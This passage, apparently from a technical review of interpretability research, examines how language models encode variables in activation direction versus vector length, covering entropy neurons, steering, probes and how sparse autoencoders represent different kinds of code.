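and is largest when the two match. An attention head can rotate one of them slightly so that the peak comes just before the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this to the real curves, each with a different offset, so that together they estimate how many characters remain.

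To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a single direction, the model would also need very long vectors for the highest counts, and normalisation would squeeze these together. A curve can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all the vectors about the same length.

In the final step, the model compares the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the next word. Late in the network, these quantities lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. This boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. The model therefore converts a curved code into a directional one before producing its output.

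### How much a linear probe recovers

The values of these variables can be read from directions or angles, and none is encoded purely in magnitude. Where magnitude matters, it seems to reflect confidence. Linear probes find all of these variables to some extent, but a high score can hide the fact that the values form a circle, a set of clusters or a curve.

| Variable | Code that the evidence favours | What a linear probe recovers |
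|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Probably categorical; nobody has established that the gaps are empty | Which category, but not whether intermediate points mean anything |
| Day of the week | Categorical, with clusters in a circle | Each day separately, but only part of the day's number |
| Approximate numerical value | Directional, with compressed spacing | Value to within a few per cent on simple text |
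| Exact digits | One circle per digit | The two coordinates of each circle; reading the digit requires an angle |
| Characters in a line | A continuous curve in six dimensions | The count to within several characters, but not the curve |
| Whether the next word fits | Directional | Most of the decision |

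## Vector length in language models: probes and interventions

In most language models, normalisation removes the length of an activation vector before any module or the unembedding reads the residual stream, which suggests that length cannot matter. *Size Doesn't Matter* concludes from this that a sparse autoencoder whose latents respond to length detects something the model discards.

The argument is right about what each module reads. But the stream itself keeps its length, so length can affect everything that follows.

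### What length changes in a normalised network

Let x be the stream at some layer, N the normalisation and F the next module. The stream then becomes x + F(N(x)). If we multiply x by a positive number α, N(αx) equals N(x), so the module's output stays the same. The new stream is

$$\alpha x+F(N(x))=\alpha\left(x+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}F(N(x))\right)$$

If a token's vector is multiplied by α before a module adds its update, the next normalisation layer removes the factor α and leaves the original vector plus an update 1/α as large. The same applies to every later module, so doubling a token's vector at one layer has the same effect as halving all later updates to it, apart from the tiny constant ε in the normalisation. This equivalence is exact only if all modules read normalised vectors, which excludes OLMo 2.

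Length therefore controls the balance between earlier and later layers, whether or not it represents anything. In almost any network, changing a vector's length affects behaviour, because changing the weight of later updates usually changes the output. This alone does not show that length carries a concept, which requires that vectors for different values of the concept differ in length and that the model uses this difference to tell the values apart. To show this, a study needs evidence that length predicts the concept on new inputs, and that giving a vector the length typical of another value changes the model's answer about that concept and little else.

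### Entropy neurons

The best-understood use of vector length is in adjusting a model's confidence in its next word. The softmax function turns the unembedding's scores for possible next words into probabilities. Halving all the scores preserves their order but makes the probabilities more even.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, described neurons that shrink the scores in this way. They called them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Such a neuron writes into the unembedding's null space, the directions that have almost no direct effect on any word's score. Its output still lengthens the vector, so the final normalisation layer divides everything by a larger number.

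Suppose the unembedding uses only the first two entries of a three-entry vector, one for each of two words, and each word's score is four times its entry after RMSNorm. The vector (2, 1, 0) gives scores of about 6.2 and 3.1, or probabilities of 96% and 4%. If an entropy neuron writes 4 into the third entry, the vector becomes (2, 1, 4) and the scores fall to about 3.0 and 1.5. The first word is still the most likely, but its probability drops to 82% and the second word's rises to 18%.

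The entropy neurons first stood out because they had large output weights but little direct effect on the scores. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the output, once with the final normalisation free to adjust and once with its divisor fixed at the original value. Fixing the divisor removed most of the neurons' effect, which shows that they act through the length. The researchers found such neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. In one case study, the neurons lowered the model's confidence when it was continuing a repeated passage, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off.

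Later work suggests that this adjustment also affects what a model writes. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. It found that entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt, and that disabling them significantly changes the generated text.

Entropy neurons are good evidence that models use length, but they don't make total length a measure of confidence. If a neuron scaled up every component of the vector by the same factor, the final normalisation would undo the change. Confidence depends on how much of the vector lies in directions the unembedding reads, compared with how much lies outside them. In the example, (2, 1, 4) and (4, 2, 8) give the same probabilities, although the second is twice as long. A probe that measures only total length would therefore track confidence closely only if everything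 else that affects length stayed fairly constant.

### Position in the variance of attention outputs

Language models normally receive explicit information about token order, for example through position embeddings, which are vectors that differ by position. Models without this information can still learn to use word order. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) identified the size of attention outputs as one possible source of information about position.

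In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Before training, attention weights are nearly equal, so the output at position m is roughly the average of m vectors:

$$o_m=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(o_m)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

The variance formula applies to each entry and assumes that the vectors $v_j$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². The vectors cancel more as more of them are averaged, so the output gets shorter. If its typical length is 10 at position 1, it is 5 at position 4 and 1 at position 100. Every entry still has mean zero at every position. By the equal-means theorem, a linear probe trained on these outputs would learn nothing about position, even though their length indicates it.

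Normalisation doesn't erase this information. The attention module adds its output to the token's own vector, which doesn't shrink with position. If the two are equally long at position 1 and roughly perpendicular, the attention output accounts for half of the squared length of the sum. Its share falls to a fifth at position 4 and a hundredth at position 99. The next normalisation layer rescales both parts together, so these shares don't change.

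Vector length encodes later positions much less precisely. With 768 independent, normally distributed entries, the length of a vector varies by about 2.6% by chance. Since position depends on the inverse square of length, an estimate from one vector would typically be off by about 5%, or 5 positions at position 100 and 50 at position 1,000. Estimates are worse on real text because words recur and their vectors share features. The shared part doesn't cancel in the average, so the length eventually stops falling.

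Chi and colleagues derived the variance at each step of an untrained transformer layer, and found that the variance still shrinks with position in a fully trained model. This shows that length contains information about position, but not that the model uses length to determine position.

Averaging also leaves information about position in the direction of the vectors, which a model could use instead of their length. The averages at positions 50 and 51 share nearly all their vectors and point almost the same way. For independent vectors, the cosine of the angle between the averages at positions m and n is $\sqrt{m/n}$ when m is smaller, which gives 0.99 for positions 50 and 51 but 0.5 for 50 and 200. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) proposed this kind of explanation in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings via Similarity of Nearby Embeddings*. They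 found that nearby vectors were more similar than distant ones in both trained and untrained models. To decide between the two explanations, a researcher would have to change the length of the attention outputs without changing their direction and check whether the model confuses positions.

### Probes that see only the length

The most direct way to test whether vector length encodes a concept such as sentiment is to train a probe on length alone. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained three linear probes for each of four datasets. One received the raw activation vector, another the vector scaled to length 1, and the third only the vector's length. They used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

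| Dataset (concept) | Raw vector | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

The table gives the average over the seven models. Scaling the vectors to length 1 never changed a model's accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

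The small difference between the first two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear probe can fail to use length even when it receives the raw vector, so removing length may not hurt its performance. The length-only probe is the better test, but its input is a single number, so it can only set one threshold. If toxic comments produced both unusually long and unusually short vectors, it would miss the pattern.

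In Gemma-2-9B, vector length varied a great deal without encoding any of these concepts. At the last token of a prompt, three-quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of length was about 53% of the mean, compared with 6% to 9% in the other six models. Yet the length-only probes did no better on Gemma than on the other models, with accuracies from 47% to 52%.

Length does reveal some other properties. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer vector than the rest. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens in their prompts, the standard deviation of vector length for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7% of the mean to 479%. Researchers who pool tokens this way could easily mistake an effect of the first position for an effect of the concept they are testing.

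Length also contains a little information about parts of speech. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) trained probes on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, to distinguish six classes of word. A probe given only the length was right 29.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A probe given only the direction was right 81.6% of the time. Length was most informative in layer 4, where the length probe's accuracy was 39.9%, and nearly useless in the middle layers.

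Their results differ on how much worse the probe does without length. In the main comparison, the probe did only 0.7 percentage points better with the full vector than with the direction alone. In the layer-by-layer results, the gap averaged almost 12 points. Length may account for some of that gap, but scaling a vector to length 1 also makes its entries much smaller. If a probe's training penalises large weights, this change of scale alone can lower its accuracy.

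### Steering with the angle held fixed

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the length of activation vectors while the models were writing. Their experiment builds on steering, which pushes activations towards a concept to make the output more positive, for example. The usual method adds a multiple of the concept's direction, which changes both the angle and the length of the vector. To separate the two, they replaced each vector with

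$$y=\beta r\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

Here r is the original length, s is the direction of the concept, and v is the part of the original direction perpendicular to s, scaled to length 1. γ sets the cosine of the angle between the new vector and s, so a value near 1 means strong steering. β multiplies the length. They applied this change at one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model.

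They measured damage to fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The table shows perplexity with steering divided by perplexity without it.

| Steering strength γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

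At the strongest setting, making the vectors 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Length had little effect on the concept, with the score for the intended behaviour varying by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls what steering does and the length controls how stable the model remains.

However, the angle affects stability far more than the length does. At the original length, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the perplexity ratio from 8 to 152. Length made the most difference at γ = 0.7, but that setting is impractical because perplexity was more than 80 times its normal value even with the longer vectors. Steering at γ = 0.7 also improved the intended behaviour by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 at γ = 0.5.

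Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for other information the model needs. This is hard to reconcile with normalisation, because the next module receives the same input whatever β is. Another possible explanation is that making the stream 20% longer is equivalent to making all later updates about 17% smaller. Those updates come from layers reading a badly distorted vector, so smaller updates could limit the damage. On either explanation, length affects behaviour here without encoding the concept.

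### Swapping directions and lengths between tokens

*Size Doesn't Matter* reports an experiment in which vector length seems to play little role. The researchers ran 500 random pairs of tokens from different prompts through Qwen3-8B. At a given layer, they gave one token's vector either the direction or the length of the other's. They then measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Replacing the direction caused 219 times as much divergence as replacing the length. Across three layers, the ratio ranged from 87 to 2,560.

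The ratio rose with depth, as the rule about later updates predicts. Deeper in the network, fewer updates remain for length to strengthen or weaken. After the last module, changing the vector's length has no effect, because the final normalisation removes the change.

But these swaps don't compare changes of equal size. The vectors for two random tokens may point in very different directions and still have similar lengths. Suppose their lengths are 100 and 110 and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Swapping the lengths moves the first vector by 10, while swapping the directions moves it by 100. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so moving the vector ten times as far could produce a hundred times the divergence. The swap experiment shows that natural differences in direction matter much more than natural differences in length, but it doesn't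 show how sensitive the model is to equal-sized changes in each.

The same researchers also tested larger changes in length, multiplying a vector by factors between 0.5 and 5, and compared the effect with that of replacing its direction with a random one. The random direction caused 2.2 times as much divergence as rescaling in layer 9, 3.5 times as much in layer 18 and 11.6 times as much in layer 27. Multiplying a vector by 5 moves it by four times its own length, whereas a random direction moves it by about 1.4 times its length. Direction still matters more in this test, but by a factor of 2 to 12 rather than hundreds.

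### Rotating and rescaling by the same distance

Vardhan and Teja tried to solve the problem of unequal changes by moving every vector the same distance. For a vector h and a chosen distance δ, they either multiplied the vector by α or rotated it by an angle θ towards a random perpendicular direction:

$$\alpha=1\pm\frac{\delta}{\lVert h\rVert},\qquad \theta=\arccos\!\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

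For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, α is 0.75 or 1.25 and θ is about 14 degrees. Vectors in the modified layers typically had lengths of 15 to 25.

They measured damage to Pythia-410M by the increase in its loss on Wikipedia sentences and by its accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences that test subject-verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model is correct on a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Before any change, it was correct on 89.5% of pairs.

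| Distance δ | Loss increase, rescaled | Loss increase, rotated | Agreement, rescaled | Agreement, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

Rotation increased the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did at a distance of 1, and 5.4 times as much at a distance of 5. Rescaling did more damage to agreement, where it lowered the score by 20.4 percentage points at a distance of 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate roles, with length especially important for grammar.

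At a distance of 5, rescaling doubled the model's perplexity and rotation multiplied it by about 43, yet the rotated model still judged agreement almost normally. This may be partly because the agreement test compares two sentences that differ by a single word. An error that lowers the probability of both by the same amount cancels out in that comparison but still raises the loss. This may explain why rotation did so little harm on the agreement test, but not why rescaling did so much.

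Vardhan and Teja used only five random seeds, but the difference on agreement is too large to be an accident of sampling. The design is a bigger problem, because they changed the vectors of all tokens in eight consecutive layers, from 8 to 15, and matched the distance only for each separate change. With a distance of 5, the rotated vectors were 35.9 away from their normal values by layer 15, and the rescaled vectors were 12.7 away. By the final layer, the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. Some of the extra loss from rotation therefore reflects a larger total change.

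Repeated rescaling can also change direction. Each downward step at this distance shortens the vector by 5, so four steps would bring a vector of length 20 close to zero if the modules added nothing in between. The updates of these layers would then largely determine the stream's direction. At the largest distance in the study, 20, a downward step reverses any vector shorter than 20, although the paper treats it as a pure change of length. Making small changes to the vector's length at a single layer would isolate the effect of length much better.

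To find the mechanism, the researchers restored parts of the normal computation. They saved the outputs of the normalisation layers from an undisturbed run and inserted them in layers 8 to 15 of the disturbed run. This removed 29.9% of the extra loss from rescaling and 13.7% of the extra loss from rotation. Restoring the attention outputs removed 15.2% of the extra loss from rescaling and 28.4% of the extra loss from rotation.

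Vardhan and Teja conclude that length acts through the normalisation layers. But when the normalisation outputs were restored, the modules in layers 8 to 15 received their normal inputs and wrote their normal updates. The remaining 70% of the damage from rescaling must therefore come from the stream they added those updates to, and from the later layers that read it. This result fits the view of length as a weight on updates better than the view that normalisation layers pass on information about length.

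They also offer a reason why length would matter for grammar. In Pythia-410M, words deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have longer vectors. The correlation is only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.04, but random changes in length would weaken any correlation with length. To show that the model uses vector length to determine grammatical depth, a researcher would need to give a word's vector the length typical of another depth and check whether the model picks the wrong subject for the verb.

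The results also differ between models. In Pythia-1.4B, rotation caused 56.8 times as much loss damage as rescaling at a distance of 2, compared with 23.2 times in the smaller model. OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, had a ratio of 32.7, but restoring its attention outputs helped more after rescaling than after rotation. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, the main result reversed, with rescaling causing about five times as much damage as rotation.

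Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalisation explains the reversal. However, both types remove the length of the vector, and TinyLlama differs from Pythia in many other ways. The fixed distances may also matter. In Pythia-410M, the ratio fell from 42.9 to 1.4 as the distance increased from 1 to 20. The same distance is a larger change for a model with shorter vectors, so comparisons between models should use a fixed fraction of the typical length. The agreement figures are for Pythia-410M, so the evidence linking length to grammar comes from one small model and one grammatical rule.

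### Length as a signal of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues claim that the length of a model's activation vectors tracks how intensively it is reasoning. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and picked out the latents that were more active when a model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. In Qwen3 models, the activity of these latents and the average length of the activation vectors both rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers.

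Their theorem connects the two through Pythagoras's rule. It assumes that reasoning adds a component to the average vector and that this component is nearly perpendicular to the original vector. The squared length then increases by about the squared length of the added component. In their measurements, the original vector was about 186 long and the reasoning component about 117, which would give a total length of about 220 if they were exactly perpendicular.

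Any perpendicular addition of the same size would lengthen the vector equally, including one for a change of language or topic, so the calculation is not specific to reasoning. The theorem also concerns the length of the average vector, whereas the experiments mostly measure the average length of individual vectors, and the two can differ. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but their average, (0, 4), has length 4.

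The main statistical evidence is a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 between vector length and the activity of the reasoning latents, which Zhang and colleagues calculated across the layers of each model. Both quantities rise with depth, so each would also correlate strongly with layer number, which makes the result weak evidence about reasoning. Comparing tokens at the same layer is more informative. In layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, vectors were consistently longer when the model reasoned step by step. But answers with step-by-step reasoning also contain different words from answers without it, and late-layer vectors were especially long at words such as "if", "but" and "so", which are common in written reasoning.

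Zhang and colleagues shrank unusually long vectors in the last quarter of the layers to a tenth of their length. In Qwen3-14B, this reduced accuracy on reasoning tests much more than shrinking the vectors of an equal share of random tokens. They interpret this as causal evidence that length is tied to reasoning.

The experiment shows that the tokens with long vectors are important, but it doesn't separate the effect of their length from that of their other properties. Multiplying a vector by 0.1 is equivalent to making all later updates to it ten times as large, which is a drastic change for any token. It also moves a long vector further than a short one. A better control would shorten the long vectors only to the normal length for their layer. The researchers would also need to test the model on tasks that require no reasoning, since a general loss of fluency would lower reasoning scores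 too.

Zhang and colleagues used length to improve answers in three ways. When a vector was unusually long, they ran the same layer on it again or added a similar long vector from earlier in the answer. They also generated several answers and chose the one whose activation vectors had the greatest total length. Together, these methods improved scores by an average of 4.5% relative to the baseline, and by 9.1% on difficult tests such as AIME, a mathematics competition. In their conference slides, they report larger gains for Qwen3 than for LLaMA3, in which length grows more gradually.

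The gains show that vector length is a useful signal, but it doesn't necessarily measure reasoning. The method that chooses among answers sums vector length over all tokens, so an answer with more words gets a higher score even if its vectors are no longer than usual. Zhang and colleagues found that a task's subject and difficulty both affect vector length, and they don't regard it as a complete measure of reasoning.

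### Signs and sizes of individual entries

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) divide the activation vector differently, arguing in *The Signs Were Always There* that the sign of each entry carries content and its size carries confidence. They took the final activation vectors of four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and replaced every positive entry with 1 and every negative entry with −1. The models kept between 56% and 94% of their top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the five most likely. When the researchers shuffled the signs among the entries, accuracy fell to zero.

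This result is about direction rather than length. All vectors of signs have the same length, √d, so they differ only in direction, and each points roughly the same way as the vector it came from. For example, (3, −1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.93. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the cosine is typically about 0.80, or an angle of 37 degrees. Shuffling the signs produces a vector nearly perpendicular to the original, so we would expect accuracy to collapse if the information is encoded in direction.

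The claim about confidence has less support. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the 800 largest entries alone predicted the next token at least as well as all of them, so size helps show which entries are informative. Testing whether size also reflects the model's confidence would require comparing the sizes with the probability of the model's answer or with how often the answer is right. The relative sizes of the entries also affect content, since removing the differences in size reduced the models' top-5 accuracy by 6% to 44%.

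Nalagatla and colleagues also tested signs in early layers. They disturbed the vector for the subject of a question, which made the model less likely to give the right answer. They then restored the original signs at one early layer but left the disturbed sizes in place. In eight models, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability, while random signs made the right answer even less likely.

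The experiment shows that restoring the signs is enough to recover the answer in these cases, but doing so also restores much of the original direction. Even if the disturbed sizes were unrelated to the original ones, the cosine between the restored and original vectors would be about 0.64 for normally distributed entries. A fair comparison of signs and sizes would also need a test that restores the original sizes and keeps the disturbed signs.

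## What sparse autoencoders do with each kind of code

After training a sparse autoencoder, researchers have to work out what its latents mean. They usually take each latent separately, collect the inputs on which it is active, and look for what those inputs have in common. This works well if each variable gets its own latent, which depends on the variable's code and on the formula that determines when a latent is active.

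### How an encoder scores a vector

For an activation vector x, an SAE's latent values z and its reconstruction $\hat x$ are

$$z=g\big(W(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i z_i d_i+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Latent i reads with $w_i$, which is row i of W, and writes with $d_i$, a dictionary direction that usually has length 1. Training sets all of these vectors and the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$. The function g turns most of the values into zeros. In a standard SAE, g is ReLU and training minimises

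$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where the sum of the values stands in for a count of the active latents. Before g acts, the score of latent i is an inner product plus a constant. If $x_c$ is the vector after subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$, the score is

$$s_i=\langle w_i,x_c\rangle+b_i=\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x_c\rVert\cos(w_i,x_c)+b_i$$

For example, suppose $w_i$ is (0.6, 0.8), $b_i$ is −2 and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The vector (1.8, 2.4) has length 3 and points in the same direction as $w_i$, so the latent's value is 3 − 2 = 1. The vector (6, 0) has length 6 and points 53 degrees away from $w_i$, so the latent's value is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. The longer vector gets the higher value even though its direction matches $w_i$ less closely.

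Other types of SAE use a different g. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. TopK keeps the k highest scores for each token. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others.

### Which shapes a single latent can pick out

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each choice of g builds in an assumption about the data. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the k highest, which suits concepts that differ in angle. Because k is the same for every token, TopK also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

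They tested the assumption about boundaries on clusters of points in two dimensions, some near the origin and some further out. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's active inputs that belong to the cluster) with recall (the share of the cluster on which the latent is active). For an outer cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 of 1. For an inner cluster, they never exceeded 0.5, because a flat boundary that includes the inner cluster also includes clusters behind it. For example, a latent active on all of the inner cluster and all of two others of the same size has a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. TopK latents did somewhat poorly on both clusters.

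A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs avoided this problem by using more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE that measures distance instead of taking inner products. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, which is a point in the space of activation vectors, and the latent values are

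$$z=\mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2\big)$$

Here λ is a scaling factor, and sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to its input. If λ is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 1, 1.5 and 9, the latents' values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A latent is active only in a region around its prototype, so it can isolate a cluster near the origin. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. On the two-dimensional clusters, the best SpaDE latents had an F1 of 1 for both the inner and outer clusters.

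SpaDE also did best on real networks. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On activations from the vision transformer DINOv2, SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 for four of ten classes of photographs, including tench (a fish) and French horn.

These tests suit SpaDE because each input belongs to exactly one class. Directional codes often combine many features in one vector. If 20 features are each present or absent independently, the vectors form about a million clusters. A ReLU SAE can represent them with 20 latents, but giving each cluster its own prototype would take about a million. Hindupur and colleagues restrict their study to mutually exclusive concepts and don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

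### Long and short vectors

A code based on whole-vector length is harder for an SAE than a cluster near the origin, because the long vectors surround the short ones. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved when ReLU latents can isolate a group of points. One latent is enough only if the group's convex hull (the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains the group) doesn't touch the convex hull of all other points. Several latents that are all active together can isolate the group if its hull contains none of the other points.

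Suppose familiar names have vectors of length 5 and unfamiliar names have vectors of length 1, in every direction of a plane. The convex hull of the short vectors contains no long ones. Three latents read in directions 120 degrees apart, and each adds a constant of 1.5. All three are active for every short vector. Every long vector extends at least 2.5 in the direction opposite to one of the three, so that latent is inactive. A name is therefore unfamiliar exactly when all three latents are active.

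"Familiar" has no such region, because the hull of the long vectors is a full disc that includes the short ones. With a constant of −1.5 instead, each latent is active only on long vectors that point roughly in its direction, and every long vector activates at least one of the three. A researcher who inspects one latent at a time would see three separate properties instead of familiarity. In 4,096 dimensions, covering every direction this way would take more than $10^{35}$ latents, so an SAE could cover only the directions common in its training data.

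Zhang and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE on a cluster surrounded by others. No single latent in either SAE would have revealed the cluster. The best ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and seven latents together reached 0.89. The best TopK latent scored 0.44, and three together reached 0.96.

### Latents that respond to length

In real language models, direction matters more than length for most concepts that researchers have tested, so a latent's dependence on length may get in the way. *Size Doesn't Matter* tested this by training SAEs on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B with a score that can ignore length:

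$$s_i=e^{\beta_i}\lVert x_c\rVert^{a_i}\cos(w_i,x_c)+b_i$$

The scale $\beta_i$ and the exponent $a_i$ are learned during training. An exponent of 1 gives the standard score, and an exponent of 0 removes the effect of length on the first term. With an exponent of 0.26, doubling the length multiplies that term by only 1.2.

The standard and cosine-scored SAEs both explained about 77% of the variance. In each of eight datasets, the researchers looked for the single latent that best predicted each label. Average accuracy over three training runs was 66.7% for the standard SAE and 81.3% for the version with a separate exponent for each latent. The table gives results from one of these runs.

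| Labels | Standard SAE | One shared exponent | One exponent per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 64.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Programming language | 51.5% | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| Profession in a biography (mean of three sets) | 61.3% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Product category | 71.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| News topic | 70.5% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Sentiment | 91.5% | 92.4% | 88.0% |

The paper attributes the gap to competition between latents. Under BatchTopK, greater length raises all of a vector's scores, so long vectors take up most of the places in a batch. About 56,000 of the standard SAE's 64,000 active latents had no counterpart in the cosine-scored SAE, and 86% of their activity occurred on the longest quarter of the vectors. On that quarter, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals, which is not apparent from the overall variance figure.

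A few extreme tokens may account for much of this. These unmatched latents were active on vectors that were on average 48 times as long as a typical vector. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token of a prompt can have an extremely long vector in Qwen models, and a latent active only on such tokens would look like a length detector.

Sentiment is the exception in the table, and the paper suggests that length carries information about it. The evidence is weak. The SAE with a shared exponent did slightly better than the standard one on sentiment, even though it also makes little use of length, and Aparin and Gaintseva's length-only probes could barely predict sentiment.

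The paper also treats the learned exponents as evidence that length is of little use, but all of them started at 0. The shared exponent settled at 0.26, the separate ones averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. In layer 27, the average exponent rose from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens of training to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Starting runs from an exponent of 1 would show whether training moves away from the standard score, but the researchers leave this to future work.

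They conclude that most of the gap comes from concepts the standard SAE never learns, but another of their experiments suggests otherwise. They took a standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens and scored its latents by cosine, without changing any weights. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 76.3%, almost the same as the 76.6% of an SAE trained with the cosine score. So the standard SAE's directions must already have contained most of the missing information, but length made it harder to read from individual latents. The change isn't a practical fix, because the share of variance explained fell from 71% to 60%.

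### Whether length latents are waste

*Size Doesn't Matter* calls the standard score wrong for normalised models. But length affects the model's confidence and the weight of later updates, so a latent that tracks length may describe something that affects the output. The eight datasets couldn't show this because none of their labels concerns confidence or the weight of later updates.

An SAE also needs length to reconstruct its input. When the researchers removed length from the score and added no learned scale, 97% of the latents stopped activating on any input and the SAE explained less than 1% of the variance. The decoder could not produce vectors of the right size. A third design divides the length out before encoding and multiplies it back in after decoding. It explained 76.7% of the variance and reached 78.3% accuracy in a single run. This looks like a good compromise for finding topics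 or languages, as long as the researcher records the length separately.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the 500 latents that best predicted a concept and compared the effect on that concept with the side effects on others. The intended effects were similar (0.44 for the standard SAE and 0.37 for the cosine-scored one), but the side effects were much larger for the standard SAE (0.30 versus 0.017). The researchers attribute this difference to the length-dependent latents. If they are right, those latents are poorly suited to editing a single concept, but they almost certainly affect the model's output. Removing them also changes the vector's direction, so the experiment doesn't show that length itself caused the side effects.

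The advantage of cosine scoring also varies between models. It was 3.4 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and disappeared in the deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. Cosine scoring is a sensible choice for finding directional codes in models like Qwen3, but a search for magnitude codes should include the standard score or the length itself.

### Order in the value of a latent

A latent can be informative even when it is active on nearly every relevant input, because its value may encode the variable. In the ratio code from *Order by Scale*, the vector contains both tokens whichever comes first, so an SAE with one latent per token would activate the same two latents for both orders, and only the latents' values would differ.

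*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* trained SAEs on this small transformer. In one SAE, the graded latent had a correlation of 0.807 with the difference in attention between the two tokens. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Rescaling the graded latent made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active.

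Rescaling a latent at zero has no effect, so the two percentages imply that this one was active in about 64% of cases. Other latents, or the part of the vector the SAE fails to rebuild, must represent the order in the other cases. Still, the intervention shows that the model's output depends on the latent's value, which a correlation can't establish.

A description that records only whether each latent is active would lose the order. It would also lose information when two variables share one axis. In the example based on BlueDot's puzzle, an SAE could have a food latent with a value of 3 on food texts that don't mention a country and 1 on food texts that do. A list of active latents would then show that a text is about food, but not whether it mentions a country. With a JumpReLU threshold of 2, the latent would be active only on food texts that don't mention a country.

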